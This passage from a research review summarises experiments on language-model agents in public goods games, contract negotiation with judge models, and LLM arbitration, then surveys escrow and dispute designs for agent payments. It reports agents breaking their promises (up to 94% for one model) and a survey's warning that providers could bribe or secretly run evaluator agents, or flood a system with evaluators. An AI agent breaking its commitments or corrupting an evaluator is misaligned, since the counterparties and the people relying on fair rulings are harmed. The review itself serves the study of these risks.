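Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the multiplier, the fines and the endowment for Llama and o1-mini to test how robust the difference between the models was. Llama chose sanctions at least 99% of the time in every version, and o1-mini between 12% and 50%. Describing the game as a community project reduced the share of free-riders among o1-mini agents from 69% to 46%.

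The models in this experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and the contrast between conventional and reasoning models may not apply to newer ones. In CoopEval, when there was no mechanism, Gemini 3 Flash defected as consistently without reasoning as with it.

### When fines reduce contributions

Agents may also avoid a group with fines because the institution is a bad one. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested small open models in a public goods game with and without fines. Four agents, who could not leave the group, played ten rounds with 20 points each per round, and each contributed point returned 0.4 to every agent. In the version with fines, an agent could spend up to 10 points fining each of the others, and every point spent took 3 from the target.

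In a well-known experiment with people, the same kind of fine raised contributions. But among the nine language models that Bin Tareaf could compare, final-round contributions fell in four, in one case by 53% of the endowment. Across 11 models, contributions tended to fall most in those that spent the most on fines (rank correlation −0.84). Two Qwen3 models never fined anyone, and their contributions did not change.

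The correlation alone can't show that fines caused the falls, since models prone to fining might differ in other ways. The comparison with and without fines is stronger evidence, because each model played both versions. Fines also had less of a decline to reverse than they do among people, whose contributions usually drop over time. Without fines, seven of the 11 models contributed more in the last round than in the first, and several ended up contributing nearly everything.

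The typical model spent 2.5 points per agent per round on fines, so each agent lost an average of 10 points, 2.5 from imposing fines and 7.5 from receiving them. Each agent gains only 12 points when the group moves from no contributions to full contributions, so fines at this rate would have used up most of the benefit even if they had produced full cooperation.

These findings may not hold for other models or prompts. Bin Tareaf also found that, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, swapping the order of the two moves listed in the prompt lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points.

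### Contracts that a judge interprets

No published experiment appears to have let language-model agents call an arbitrator after a dispute. CoopEval tested mediators, but its results can't substitute for such an experiment because the mediators made moves on the agents' behalf. They therefore never had to find out who had broken an agreement, and no losing party could refuse to comply.

The closest experiment tests agreements that a third party interprets as the game goes on. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two agents crossed a board of coloured squares. Entering a square used up a chip of its colour, and each agent held mostly chips of one colour, so the two often needed each other's help. They could promise to supply chips for each other's later moves, but could break those promises. Without contracts, agents failed to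 supply chips for 32% of the moves they had promised to cover. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B.

Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a judge model turned the agreement into a short program that made the payments automatically. In another, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and at every turn the judge reread the whole negotiation to decide whether the agreement covered the proposed move.

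On boards where each agent needed two chips from the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with the program contract, and only 46% with the ordinary-language contract, which a judge interpreted. The judge was highly accurate, so its rulings don't seem to explain the low rate. Both kinds of contract covered only about 1.3 squares per agent on average, so the agents still had some trading to do. Agents with the ordinary-language contract made fewer further deals, and when they refused one, they usually said that the contract already covered what they needed.

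An arbitration service could have a similar effect if agents relied on it and left the details of a deal unresolved. But the experiment can't show whether it would, or whether access to an arbitrator makes agents concede less, because the judge ruled automatically and for free at every turn. No agent had to decide whether to bring a case or settle it.

On some boards, one agent could reach the goal alone and the other needed help. On these boards, the programmed contracts raised the score of the agent that needed help by 68% but did not significantly raise the other agent's score. An agent that understood it could succeed alone might refuse all contracts or demand something in return for signing. Across all boards and contract types, agents accepted 86% of the contracts. Each model played only against itself, and most models played each board once per contract type.

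### Language models as arbitrators

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* that agents may trade too quickly for people to supervise each deal. Marketplaces may therefore want software to settle small disputes. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) tests language models on past disputes from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. When users contest the outcome of a bet, holders of a digital token vote on it. Advanced models that could look up public information closely matched the final rulings and gave stable answers, but they could not reliably predict from a bet's rules whether a dispute would arise.

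This is evidence that language models can interpret public information much as the voters did. A dispute over the latch on a bicycle would be harder to decide, because the evidence would come mainly from the buyer and seller, who both have reason to mislead. The test also used past disputes, so it did not measure how traders would behave if they knew a language model would decide.

### Escrow and disputes in agent payment systems

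Several payment systems for agents hold the buyer's money in escrow, where a third party or program keeps it until a condition is met. In ERC-8183, a protocol described in *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a client deposits the payment for a job and a provider does the work. An evaluator then accepts the result, which releases the payment, or rejects it, which refunds the client. Unlike an arbitrator, the evaluator rules on every job, whether or not the parties disagree. The evaluator also cannot split the payment when the work is only partly faulty. If a $65 bicycle had a fault worth $18, the seller would get either $65 or nothing.

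Virtuals Protocol's Agent Commerce Protocol also lets a third-party agent check the work before the escrow pays. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), the evaluator is optional, and its fee comes out of the provider's payment. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security problems in agent commerce, warns that a provider could bribe the evaluator or secretly run it. An attacker could also create many evaluators to make it more likely that one is chosen.

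One remedy in the survey is to make evaluators put down a deposit that they lose if they are caught in misconduct. The deposit would have to be large if misconduct were hard to detect. With a 10% chance of detection, for example, a $20 bribe would be worth taking unless the deposit were more than $200.

*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) proposes a system closer to arbitration. An escrow holds each payment, and an arbiter can resolve a challenge raised within a fixed period. But the arbiter is optional, and the protocol treats the seller's order system as the authority on whether the seller delivered and how much it should refund. A buyer without access to an arbiter would therefore depend on the seller's records in a dispute.

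Other proposals deal with evidence. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed records of what a person authorised and what the merchant offered, and its specification explains how to combine them in a dispute. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that these records don't show whether the signed purchase matched what the person had asked for. A completed payment also doesn't show that the seller did what it promised. *RAILS* (2026) tries to address this by grading evidence and blocking any significant payment whose evidence falls below the required grade. In the bicycle example, signed records could prove the price and the wording of the offer, but someone would still have to inspect the latch.

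These pieces don't yet form a common procedure. *Agent-OSI* (2026), a proposed architecture for agent networks, calls disputes "especially under-specified" and asks for a basic interface with time limits, rules of evidence and roles for arbitrators. In a February 2026 post reproduced in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), an AI agent proposed an escrow system whose arbitrators put up collateral and can split the money between the parties, which would solve the problem of partial failures. The agent called this the first complete legal system for autonomous agents, but the post gives no evidence that anyone has used it to settle a dispute.

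Enforcement is easiest while the money is still in escrow, particularly because the systems that *Tempting the Agent* covers don't necessarily link an agent's identity to a verified person or firm. The challenge period therefore has to be long enough for the buyer to discover a fault, but a longer period makes honest sellers wait longer for their money.
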